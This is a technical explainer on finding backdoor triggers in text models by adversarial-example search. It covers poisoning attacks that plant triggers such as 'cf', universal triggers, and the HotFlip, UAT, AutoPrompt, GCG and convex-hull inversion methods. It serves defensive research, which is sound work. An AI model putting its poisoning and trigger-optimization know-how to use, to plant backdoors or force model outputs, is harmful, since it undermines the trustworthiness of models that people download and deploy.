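# Finding backdoor triggers in text models with adversarial-example search

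## Backdoor triggers and adversarial inputs in text models

A backdoor in a text model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain piece of text, called the trigger. The trigger can make a spam filter let spam through, a sentiment classifier label a hostile review as favourable, or a chatbot comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Attackers usually plant the backdoor by altering some of the training data. Ordinary accuracy tests miss it because the model performs about as well as any other without the trigger, and the testers don't know what the trigger is.

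Backdoors matter mostly because few organisations train their models from scratch. They download a model or pay somebody else to train it, and never see the training data. One way to check such a model is to search for a trigger directly, using only the model and a few normal sentences. The search methods come from research on adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to make a model give a wrong or chosen output. Adversarial inputs also work on models without backdoors. This causes most of the difficulty, because a string that has the right effect may not be a trigger that an attacker planted.

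### From a sentence to a label

*Behind the pipeline*, a course page from Hugging Face, which hosts many of the models people download, gives the numbers at every stage as a classifier labels the sentence "I hate this so much!" as positive or negative. The classifier uses DistilBERT, a compact relative of Google's language model BERT.

First, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The five words and the exclamation mark become 1045, 5223, 2023, 2061, 2172 and 999, and the tokenizer adds the markers 101 at the start and 102 at the end. It may split longer words into several tokens. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, which presents a method for finding backdoors in text classifiers, gives the example of "judgements", which becomes "judgement" and "s".

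The numbers are arbitrary row labels for a table inside the model. The table has one row for each of roughly 30,000 tokens, and each row is a list of 768 numbers, called the token's embedding. The model looks up the eight rows for the sentence and from then on works only with those vectors. The transformer, the main body of the network, mixes them so that each reflects its context, and a small final layer turns the result into one score per label. Here the scores are 4.1692 for negative and −3.3464 for positive. A softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, giving probabilities of 0.9995 and 0.0005.

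The other quantity needed is the loss, which measures how far the model is from giving a particular label. For a classifier, it is normally minus the logarithm of that label's probability. The loss on this sentence is about 0.0005 for the label "negative" and about 7.5 for "positive". To make the classifier call the sentence positive, someone has to change the text so that the loss for "positive" falls close to zero.

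Every step from the embeddings to the loss is smooth arithmetic, so one can compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each of the 768 numbers in each embedding changed slightly. The gradient can't be carried back through the table lookup to the token numbers, because a small change in a token number has no useful meaning. There is no row 5223.1, and row 5224 may hold a word unrelated to "hate". Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, give this lookup as one of two reasons why nobody can optimize a text trigger directly; the other is that tokens are discrete. A pixel can get slightly brighter, so gradient methods apply directly to images, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

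Following the gradient to a better embedding almost never leads to a row of the embedding table, and a user can only type tokens. Brute force isn't an option either, because BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, which makes about 28 trillion three-token sequences, and each would have to be tested on a batch of sentences. The search methods in the following sections all use the gradient even though it doesn't lead directly to a token.

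### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, describe a basic backdoor attack on a classifier of film reviews. (An LSTM is a type of network common in language work before transformers.) The attacker picks a harmless sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie last weekend", inserts it at a random point in some negative reviews, changes their labels to positive and adds them to the training set. The model's owner then trains it as usual. The mislabelled reviews have only the inserted sentence in common, so training ties that sentence to the positive label. Because its position varied, the trigger sentence later works anywhere in a review.

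An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a small share of the training data. Dai and Chen poisoned about 100 of 10,000 training reviews (1%) and reached an attack success rate (ASR) of around 95%. ASR is the share of inputs whose predicted label the trigger changes to the one the attacker wants. Accuracy on normal reviews stayed within 2% of a clean model's.

In symbols, following Shen and colleagues, training on poisoned data looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize

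$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_p}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x\oplus t^*),\,y^*\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $D$ is the clean data, and $D_p$ is the set of texts that the attacker chose to poison. The planted trigger is $t^*$, the target is $y^*$, and $\oplus$ means inserting one piece of text into another. The first term is the ordinary training loss and accounts for the model's good behaviour on clean text. The second trains the backdoor. If the attack has worked, the second term is very small by the end of training, which a defender can hope to exploit.

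Triggers can be much shorter than a sentence. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used rare fragments such as "cf" and "bb" to trigger a backdoor planted in the weights of a general-purpose model, which a victim would then download and train further on their own task. Adding "cf" to one sentence about a "lifeless" film raised the model's confidence that the sentence was positive from 0.10% to 100%. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, the triggers flipped every negative test sentence to positive, while accuracy on clean text was 93.1%, against 92.9% for an untouched model. The untouched model labelled only 4.2% of negative sentences as positive when the same fragments were inserted, so the flips came from the tampering rather than the fragments themselves. Kurita, Michel and Neubig chose rare fragments because a common word like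 "the" would set off the backdoor on unrelated text, where somebody would notice, and the victim's further training would probably overwrite it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays roughly constant as models and their training sets grow. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Nobody would find so few documents by reading the data, which is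 a good argument for being able to examine the finished model.

### Adversarial inputs, and the universal ones in particular

To find an adversarial input, an attacker takes a finished model that nobody has tampered with and looks for a change to the input that produces the wrong output. In NIST's taxonomy, this happens entirely at deployment, whereas backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. Kurita and colleagues similarly distinguish ordinary models' natural susceptibility to carefully chosen changes from a backdoor, which is an artificial weakness to a change of the attacker's choosing.

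Much adversarial text is input-specific. The attacker changes a few words in one review until the label flips. There is no reason to expect the same changes to work on a different review, so input-specific attacks are a poor model of a backdoor trigger, which is meant to work on any input.

Universal triggers are a much closer match to backdoor triggers. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a single token sequence that would change a model's output on any input from a dataset. They excluded obvious sentiment words from the search, since a word like "amazing" would be expected to make a review look positive. For a normally trained sentiment classifier, they found the sequence "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when added to the start of each review. A one-word sequence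 cut accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word sequence cut it to 13%.

This closely resembles Dai and Chen's result. In both cases, adding a fixed and fairly innocuous string to almost any review makes the model give it the label the attacker wants. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) even describes a universal perturbation as a "ghost" backdoor, an intrinsic property of the model whether or not anyone has tampered with it. The survey also notes that a backdoor attacker can choose any trigger, while a universal perturbation depends on the model and has to be discovered, and that planted triggers usually have a much higher success rate. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) similarly observes that both methods add a feature that pushes the model to a certain output, but the adversarial attacker must analyse the model to find such a feature, while the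 backdoor attacker introduces it during training.

These distinctions are correct but of limited use to a defender, who has only the model and not the history that would show who chose the string. The defender can measure the success rate, but it is a matter of degree, and a strong universal trigger may succeed more often than a badly planted backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call backdoors and adversarial inputs "very similar" in behaviour in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme that ran public contests in backdoor detection. They say that a strong misclassification when a patch is added could come from either. The organisers tried to widen the gap by making their test models robust to adversarial inputs, but false alarms remained a major issue throughout.

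### What the defender has, and what the search minimizes

A scanner is a method that judges whether a model has a backdoor without seeing any triggered input. Its user has usually downloaded a classifier and wants to know whether to use it. Shen and colleagues assume full access to the weights and a small set of clean data, with no knowledge of the trigger, the target or the poisoned examples. Liu and colleagues assume up to 20 clean sentences per class. With so few sentences and tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, the search may well find a sequence that fits those sentences but does worse on new ones.

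The method that most of the later sections build on is trigger inversion, which means recovering a trigger from a trained model by optimizing an inserted sequence towards a supposed target. For a candidate sequence $t$ and a label $y$, the inversion loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(t,y)\;=\;\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x\in D'}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x\oplus t),\,y\big),$$

where $D'$ is the defender's set of clean sentences. In words: insert $t$ into every clean sentence, run the model, and average the loss towards $y$. If $t$ does nothing, a sentence like "I hate this so much!" contributes about 7.5 when $y$ is "positive". If $t$ drives the probability of "positive" up to 99% on every sentence, the average falls to about 0.01.

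The defender doesn't know the target label, so the search has to run once for each label. For a model with the labels "positive" and "negative", it finds the sequence with the lowest loss when "positive" is the target, records the sequence and its loss, and then does the same for "negative". The search returns a sequence for any model, so finding one isn't evidence of a backdoor. Shen and colleagues assume that in a backdoored model the loss should be far lower for the true target than for the other labels, and that the lowest loss in a backdoored model should be far below the lowest loss in a clean one. The section on detection discusses how low the loss must be. Liu and colleagues point out that some backdoors only flip inputs from one particular class, which complicates the search when the model has more than two labels. To catch these backdoors, the defender has to search over pairs of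 source and target labels, which for ten labels means 90 searches instead of ten.

The idea came from image models. In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, reasoned that a backdoor allows a very small change to move any image into the target class. For each label, they optimized a colour pattern and a mask that sets how far the pattern overwrites each pixel, minimizing the classification loss plus a penalty on the mask's size. If one label needed a much smaller mask than the rest, they took it to be the target. This flagged all six of their backdoored models and none of the six clean counterparts. The recovered triggers worked on over 97.5% of images, at least as well as the planted ones, but did not always match them. In two face-recognition models, they were far smaller than the planted triggers and in a different part of the image. In one of these models, the recovered mask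 had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and that the size penalty also removes redundant parts.

Going back to text, the inversion loss has the same form as the objective that Wallace and colleagues minimized in order to attack clean models. The attacker and the defender are running the same search. It helps to have a name for what they are searching through. For a given model $f$, let $A$ be the set of all short sequences that move most clean samples to one target:

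$$A=\big\{\,t:\ |t|\le m,\ \text{and for some } y,\ f(x\oplus t)=y\ \text{for at least a share } \rho \text{ of clean } x \text{ not labelled } y\,\big\}.$$

The defender chooses the length limit $m$ and the share $\rho$, with $\rho$ above one half. The definition does not depend on how a sequence came to have its effect.

If backdoor triggers are a subset of adversarial inputs, a good enough search for universal adversarial text could expose every backdoor. Whether it would depends on the answers to three questions about $A$.

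The three-word trigger of Wallace and colleagues makes it implausible that $A$ is empty in every clean model. If it were, finding any member would prove that somebody had tampered with the model. The practical question is how often clean models have members of $A$, and at what length and success rate.

The search may not return the planted member of $A$. A backdoored model may have many working triggers, meaning sequences that produce the backdoor's output whether or not anyone planted them, and the inversion loss does not reward finding the attacker's own. This may not matter for deciding whether the model is backdoored, but it matters a good deal for filtering the trigger out of incoming text or working out who planted it.

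The planted trigger may not be in $A$. The definition assumes a short, fixed sequence that works on most inputs, but an attacker could plant a different kind of trigger.

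## Token search guided by gradients

The searches in this section use the gradient to estimate how replacing one token with another would change the loss. They use these estimates to shortlist replacement tokens, and most then run the model on the shortlist to see which replacement actually lowers the loss.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to attack classifiers that read text one character at a time. In one example, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changes the classifier's label for a news item about Soweto from "World" (57% confidence) to "Science/Technology" (95%). Finding that swap by trial and error would require running the classifier once for every possible character in every position. HotFlip instead needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

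The estimate comes from a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line near the current point. Let $e$ be the embedding of the token now at some position, and let $g=\nabla_e\mathcal{L}$ be the gradient of the loss there. A small change $\delta$ to the embedding changes the loss by about $\delta^\top g$. Swapping in a token with embedding $e'$ changes the embedding by $e'-e$, so

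$$\mathcal{L}(e')-\mathcal{L}(e)\;\approx\;(e'-e)^\top g.$$

If the value is negative, the swap should lower the loss. The term $e^\top g$ is the same for every replacement, so ranking the vocabulary only requires computing $e'^\top g$ for each row of the embedding table. BERT's table has 30,522 rows of 768 numbers, so this takes about 23 million multiplications. Wallace and colleagues note that the ranking takes less computation than a single forward pass in any of the models they attacked.

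Many papers write the same estimate with one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the embedding table by a token's one-hot vector gives the same result as looking up its row. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that the multiplication has a gradient and the lookup doesn't. The one-hot gradient has one entry per token in the vocabulary, and the entry for a token with embedding $e'$ is $e'^\top g$. Subtracting the current token's entry gives the formula above.

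Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to raise the loss on the correct label, so they chose the swap with the highest estimated change in loss. A trigger search tries to lower the loss on a target output, so it chooses the swap with the lowest estimate. To make $r$ changes, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each one and keeps the $b$ best partly changed texts, called a beam. This takes on the order of $br$ forward and backward passes. Computing the exact loss for every possible change would take on the order of $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ is the number of possible characters.

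HotFlip can also swap whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues only allowed swaps that were likely to preserve a sentence's meaning, and one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the test sentences it had classified correctly. A defender looking for a trigger doesn't need this restriction, because an inserted sequence has no original meaning to preserve.

### Universal Adversarial Triggers, step by step

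Wallace and colleagues turned HotFlip into Universal Adversarial Triggers (UAT), a search for one sequence that works on many inputs.

1. Choose a trigger length, fill the trigger with a dummy word such as "the", and put it in front of every sentence in a batch.
2. Run the model on the batch, compute the loss towards the target label, and average the gradient at each trigger position over the batch.
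3. Starting from the left, use the linear estimate to list the $k$ most promising tokens for the first position. A typical $k$ is 20.
4. Put each candidate into the trigger, run the model on the batch again, and keep the sequences with the lowest loss. A typical beam holds five.
5. Move to the next position and extend the search from each sequence in the beam. After the last position, start again with a new batch, and continue until the trigger settles.

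Averaging makes the trigger universal because a token that greatly helps on one review but hurts on the other nineteen gets a poor score. With five sequences in the beam and 20 candidates for each, a position requires 100 exact evaluations on the batch, while trying BERT's whole vocabulary would require more than 150,000.

Wallace and colleagues found that the choice of starting words made little difference. Different random starts ended at a similar loss, which they take to mean that a model has multiple effective triggers. Considering more candidates per position greatly improved the results. A wider beam helped little against classifiers but a lot against models that answer questions about a passage. They also tried a small gradient step in embedding space followed by a move to the nearest real token, but this converged more slowly than the linear estimate.

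### Why the candidates need exact scores

An invented example shows what can go wrong if the search relies on the estimate. Suppose that embeddings have two numbers instead of 768, the current token sits at $(0,0)$, the loss there is 4, and the gradient is $(2,-1)$. The second of three possible replacements sits at $(-1,1)$, so the estimated change in loss is $(-1)(2)+(1)(-1)=-3$. Suppose the true loss at a point $(x,y)$ is $4+2x-y+\tfrac12x^2+3y^2$, which has this gradient at the origin. The true loss at $(-1,1)$ is then 4.5, so the replacement raises the loss by 0.5 instead of lowering it by 3.

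| Token | Embedding | Estimated change | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | −2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| B | (−1, 1) | −3 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| C | (1, 1) | +1 | 5.0 | 8.5 |

A search that takes the token with the best estimate moves to B, and the loss rises from 4 to 4.5. A search that shortlists the best two and runs the model on both finds that A is better, and the loss falls to 2.5. The gradient is right that moving from the origin towards B lowers the loss at first. The loss falls to about 3.4 a little under halfway and then rises, but the search can't stop at that low point because there is no token there.

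Exact scoring corrects the linear estimate's mistakes only among shortlisted tokens. If the estimate had ranked A third and the search had shortlisted two tokens, the search would never have tested A.

### AutoPrompt and Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi et al., 2020) adapts UAT to find out what a language model already knows. It adds a few trigger tokens and a blank to each film review, then searches for the tokens that make the model fill the blank with a suitable word. At each step, it takes one trigger position, shortlists $k$ tokens with the linear estimate, and runs the model on all $k$.

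AutoPrompt computes the exact scores on a different batch from the one that produced the gradient. This reduces the risk of choosing a token that only suits a handful of sentences, which is a real danger for a defender with 20 samples per class. AutoPrompt also measures the trigger on held-out data after every iteration and returns the best one from the whole run, so a bad swap late in the search doesn't make the returned trigger worse. The best sequence for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, the model labelled reviews with 91.4% accuracy without any training on the task, compared with 85.2% for a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand. The model had not been tampered with, so finding nonsense text that strongly affects a model's output is weak evidence of tampering.

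Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), changes how the search chooses a position. AutoPrompt picks one position before testing whether any swap there lowers the loss. GCG shortlists $k$ tokens for every position, randomly samples $B$ single-token swaps from the combined pool, computes the exact loss for each, and makes the best swap. Zou and colleagues found that GCG substantially outperformed AutoPrompt with the same number of exact evaluations per step, which account for most of the computation. They describe the size of the improvement as surprising for such a seemingly minor change.

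GCG's target is text that the model should generate, so the loss is that text's negative log probability. The search would work equally well with a classifier's loss.

GCG uses the linear estimate to choose which tokens enter the pool, then samples from the pool uniformly, so a token's rank within it has no effect. The estimate only has to be good enough to put some useful tokens among the top few hundred, because GCG chooses the swap by the true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the backward pass with a prediction of the gradient that takes little compute.

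### From attack to scanner

A defender can turn any of these attacks into a scanner by running it once for each label, as in any trigger inversion, and keeping the final loss or ASR as evidence. Each run uses clean samples from every class except the target. The model already gives samples from the target class that label without a trigger, so including them would make any sequence look effective.

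Shen and colleagues ran UAT this way as a baseline for their own scanner, with 20 samples per class, a ten-token trigger and 200 rounds of optimization. They compared the lowest final loss with a threshold they had set on other models. Trying every label takes a lot of computation for named-entity recognition, where a model labels each word as a person, a place and so on, so they ran 20 rounds for every pair of source and target labels and continued with only the two most promising. On one graphics card, a UAT scan took about four minutes for a sentiment classifier and ten to twelve minutes for the other types of model.

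When a search ends at a high loss, an attacker has no attack, but a defender has to decide whether the model is clean or the search was too weak to find the trigger. The defender can't tell which from the final loss alone.

### When the linear estimate points the wrong way

The estimate leaves out the curvature of the loss. The leading missing term is $\tfrac12(e'-e)^\top H(e'-e)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, so along a given line this term grows with the square of the distance. Ordinary gradient descent can reduce the error by taking a smaller step, but a token search can't, because it has to move the full distance from one token to another. If the loss has many steep rises and dips between tokens, the slope at the current token may have little to do with the loss at the others.

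Shen and colleagues show this on a backdoored question-answering model, where UAT's loss kept jumping up and down from round to round without settling at a low value. They attribute this to the linear estimate, which can give the wrong direction on such a surface. UAT didn't have the problem of finding embeddings that match no token, because each loss they plotted was for a real token sequence. When they compared two sentiment classifiers, one backdoored and one clean, UAT ended at about the same loss for both, so a scanner that relies on a loss threshold would miss that backdoor.

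This comparison is somewhat unfair to UAT because Shen and colleagues ran it with $k=1$, so it took the token with the best estimate without trying others. In the invented example, this search moves to B. Wallace and colleagues had already found that more candidates help greatly. Even so, UAT classified between 78% and 90% of the models correctly, depending on the task, so the estimate is often good enough. These experiments don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the rugged surface and how much from $k=1$.

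Exact scoring wouldn't fully solve the problem. All these methods change one token at a time, so they can get stuck at a sequence that no single swap improves, even though changing two tokens together would. Cardoso and colleagues had this problem when they used GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of a language model. The starting text strongly affected whether the search succeeded, and prompts optimized in parallel often ended at drastically different losses. Wallace and colleagues had found that different starting points led to similar losses, but they tested small classifiers, and one run may not be enough on a large model. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger-inversion loss oscillated so severely on large language models that the search couldn't converge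 reliably.

### Newer searches, and which of them have looked for triggers

Much of the recent work on prompt optimization has aims other than recovering planted triggers. Cardoso and colleagues studied internal features with a method that starts from several separate beams, to avoid dead ends, and then switches at random between gradient-guided swaps and swaps to which the language model assigns high probability. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent designs new optimizers for attacks, starting from more than 30 published ones. Both kinds of optimizer could in principle minimize an inversion loss.

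GCG has been used more in trigger recovery. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG won a 2023 contest by producing nearly every target output, though it recovered few of the planted triggers. *Patronus* (2025) applies HotFlip's estimate to pre-trained language models, which have no task labels yet to serve as targets, so its loss compares the model's outputs for different sentences that contain the same candidate trigger. *Patronus* also restricts the search to a dictionary of whole words, because swapping tokens independently can produce combinations that don't form valid text.

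Other defenders search without gradients. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) grow a trigger one token at a time from a selected list of single tokens, and report that this reliably recovers planted phrases. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a similar search. For each possible target class, it scores every single token and keeps the best $N$. It then tries adding another token to each of these, in every order, and again keeps the best $N$. It stops when a longer sequence no longer improves the score by more than a set fraction. This search avoids the errors of a linear estimate, but it will discard the first token of a planted phrase at the start unless that token has some effect without the rest.

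*BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a second language model to propose triggers and feeds back the suspect model's loss as a reward. In the paper's example, the second model found the planted trigger "cf" after a dialogue of 3,607 tokens. Rare two-letter fragments are common triggers in the backdoor literature, which the second model may well have been trained on, so this example doesn't show that the method would find an unusual trigger.

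*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the largest direct test of gradient search, built about 800 backdoored language models with up to 70 billion parameters and tried to recover the planted triggers. GCG and the other gradient-based methods it tested never recovered one. GCG searched for a five-token sequence over up to 300 steps. At each step it had a pool of 1,280 possible swaps, 256 per position, and made 256 exact evaluations, for a total of at most 76,800. A plain look-up did better. It inserted about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens and trigger by ASR. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

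The two methods had different tasks. Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger on the look-up's list themselves and inserted each candidate where the trigger had been in training. GCG had to build its sequence from scratch, and its objective was to make the model begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Many sequences do that without any backdoor, so GCG could minimize its loss perfectly and still return something other than the trigger. Even so, the result suggests that a defender should test every possible one-token trigger exactly before trying more complex methods, since that is feasible and doesn't depend on the gradient. Checking every three-token trigger this way would take trillions of tests.

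In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) used gradients to adjust token weights gradually instead of swapping one token for another. Their algorithm, SODA, gives each position a set of weights over the whole vocabulary and regularly checks whether the highest-weighted tokens solve the problem. They tested it on recovering the exact input behind a known output. Given the model's full scores for the next token, SODA recovered 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens, compared with 11.8% for GCG with a similar amount of computing time. Given only 25 tokens of output text, SODA recovered 3.6% and GCG 1.7%. A defender who suspects a particular harmful output is closer to the text-only situation, because they don't know the exact scores a triggered model would produce.

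In a preliminary experiment on a public benchmark model with planted backdoors, SODA found six triggers in under 1,000 iterations, and they matched the planted ones exactly. Skapars and colleagues suggest that SODA outperforms GCG because it computes gradients at blends of tokens as well as at real token sequences, while GCG computes them only at real sequences.

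## Searching the convex hull of word embeddings

A search can avoid long jumps between tokens by representing each unknown trigger token as a weighted average of real tokens' embeddings. SODA and several scanners do this. The average can change by tiny amounts, so ordinary gradient descent applies. The difficulty comes at the end, when each average has to be converted into a real token that can be entered as text.

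### Tokens as weighted averages

Let $e_1,\dots,e_V$ be the rows of the embedding table. Their convex hull is the set of all weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one:

$$\mathcal{H}=\Big\{\sum_{j=1}^{V}\alpha_j e_j\ :\ \alpha_j\ge 0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{V}\alpha_j=1\Big\}.$$

The hull contains every real token's embedding, since a one-hot weight vector gives the embedding of the token it selects. For three tokens with two-dimensional embeddings, the hull is a triangle with the embeddings at its corners.

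A gradient step applied directly to the weights could make some of them negative. The usual remedy is to optimize free parameters $w_{ij}$, which can be any real numbers, and compute the weights with a softmax. At trigger position $i$, the weights and the blend $v_i$ are

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(w_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_{ik})},\qquad v_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}e_j.$$

The blend $v_i$ then goes into the model in place of a token's embedding. With a large vocabulary, a token dominates the blend only if its parameter is far above the others. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) represents real text as such blends by setting the right token's parameter 20 above all the others, which gives it a weight of 0.99994 in a vocabulary of 30,522. A difference of 10 would give it a weight of only 0.42.

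The invented tokens from the previous section show how the search moves. A is at $(-1,0)$, B at $(-1,1)$ and C at $(1,1)$. The loss at $(x,y)$ is $4+2x-y+\tfrac12x^2+3y^2$, so the tokens have losses of 2.5, 4.5 and 8.5. The search starts with all three parameters at zero.

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Blend | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | (−0.33, 0.67) | 4.06 |
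| After one step | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.08 | (−0.84, 0.33) | 2.67 |
| Best blend | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | (−1, 0.17) | 2.42 |

By the chain rule, the gradient for token $j$'s parameter is $\alpha_j(e_j-v)^\top g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the blend $v$. This is HotFlip's estimate for a move from the blend to token $j$, multiplied by the token's current weight. The gradient starts at −1.04 for A, −0.04 for B and 1.07 for C, so a step of size 1 raises A's parameter and lowers C's. Unlike HotFlip, this search can move a short distance and compute a new gradient. But because of the factor $\alpha_j$, a token with almost no weight has almost no gradient, so the search is slow to bring back a token it has dropped.

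In this example, rounding the best blend to its highest-weighted token works because that token, A, is also the best real token. But no real token reaches the blend's loss of 2.42, since A's loss is 2.5.

### ASCC, a hull over a few synonyms

*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses the convex hull to protect classifiers from attackers who replace words with synonyms. The average film review in its dataset allows about $6^{108}$ combinations of synonyms, far too many to train on. The paper's method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), builds a hull for each word from the embeddings of its roughly ten substitutes. It searches these hulls for the blends that most damage the classifier's output, then trains the classifier to withstand them.

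The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the substitutes. Earlier defences used a ball or a box instead. A ball can miss some of the substitutes, and a box includes a lot of empty space. In the invented example, the smallest box around A, B and C has twice the area of the triangle. Dong and colleagues note that the excess can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

ASCC also pushes each blend towards a real word. For a text of $n$ words, it maximizes

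$$\mathcal{L}-\mu\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(\alpha_i),\qquad H(\alpha_i)=-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}.$$

The entropy $H$ is zero for a one-hot weight vector and highest when all the weights are equal, at about 2.3 for ten words. The coefficient $\mu$ sets how strongly the search avoids even blends. For one type of network, adding the entropy term to training with $\mu=10$ raised accuracy under a substitution attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

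ASCC worked well as a defence. Under a different substitution attack, an LSTM classifier trained with ASCC got 79% of film reviews right, compared with 72.5% for one trained on HotFlip's substitutions and 1% for one trained normally. However, ASCC training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 88.5% to 82.5%.

Dong and colleagues could tolerate some blends of word embeddings that match no word, because training on them still makes the classifier more robust. But a defender looking for a trigger needs a blend that matches a real word, since any other blend isn't a trigger.

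### One hull for the whole vocabulary

A scanner has no original word to start from, so it has no list of synonyms. Shen and colleagues therefore use a single hull over all 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. Each trigger position has its own weights over these tokens, so a ten-token trigger has 305,220 free parameters. The scanner puts the weighted blends of embeddings into the inversion loss in place of the candidate sequence and lowers the loss by gradient descent.

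The much larger vocabulary creates an ambiguity that the three-token example doesn't have. Each position has 30,521 independent weights, but the loss depends only on the blend, which is 768 numbers. The weights can therefore change in at least 29,753 independent directions without changing the blend, and two searches can reach the same blend with quite different tokens having the largest weights. So a low loss doesn't determine which tokens a defender should read off, unless the weights are already close to one-hot.

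Shen and colleagues adapted ASCC as a baseline for their scanner by extending its hull to the whole vocabulary. ASCC classified between 69% and 83% of models correctly, depending on the task and dataset, and did worse than UAT on every dataset. On one backdoored question-answering model, the loss fell quickly as the search settled on a blend that wasn't near the trigger. The entropy term then forced the weights towards a single token at each position, and the resulting tokens had a high loss. On a pair of sentiment models, ASCC, like UAT, ended at similar losses for the backdoored model and the clean one.

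ASCC might have done better with other settings. Shen and colleagues kept $\mu$ at 10, the value that had worked for short lists of synonyms. Equal weights over 30,522 tokens have an entropy of 10.3, compared with 2.3 for a short list, so the same $\mu$ gives a much larger penalty at the start of a search.

### Why a low loss inside the hull proves little

The hull contains every token's embedding, so the lowest loss in the hull can't be higher than the loss of any real sequence of the same length. If the lowest loss in the hull were high, that would rule out a trigger of that length for that target, but gradient descent can't guarantee that it has found the lowest point. A low loss doesn't establish that a trigger exists, because the low point may be a blend of embeddings with no good token nearby.

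In the previous section's example, the loss dips at such a point, slightly nearer to the current token than to B. A search of the hull of those two tokens would end there, and rounding to the token with more weight would lead back to the current token and its loss of 4.

Shen and colleagues argue that this is a general problem for language models. During training, a model processes only the embeddings of real tokens, so its behaviour elsewhere is largely undefined. When they optimized the weights directly, the search could end with a little weight on every token and a very small loss, for clean and backdoored models alike. Their main remedy is to lower the softmax temperature gradually. Without it, their scanner flagged 18 or 19 of the 20 backdoored models in each of three tasks, but also 13 to 15 of the 20 clean ones.

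Model behaviour between tokens may not be entirely undefined. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that models respond in a fairly orderly way to blends of two related words. They treat a blend of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and whether it meows depends on how much of each word is in the blend. But these results don't show that the hull search works. A scanner optimizes over blends of thousands of unrelated tokens at ten positions and keeps whichever gives the lowest loss, so it can find rare points where the model behaves oddly, even if the model responds sensibly to most blends.

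### Free embedding search and the "lankan" example

A search can also drop the weights and optimize the embedding's 768 numbers directly. This free embedding search can leave the hull. In the three-token example, the lowest loss anywhere is 1.92, at $(-2,0.17)$, which is outside the triangle. The best blend has a loss of 2.42.

The hull does limit how strange a blend can be. A blend can't be longer than the longest token embedding, and each of its numbers must lie between the lowest and highest values in the matching column of the embedding table. Liu and colleagues give this limit as the reason the weights should sum to one. Without that constraint, the embedding could become exceptionally large and make the model behave in ways that training never shaped.

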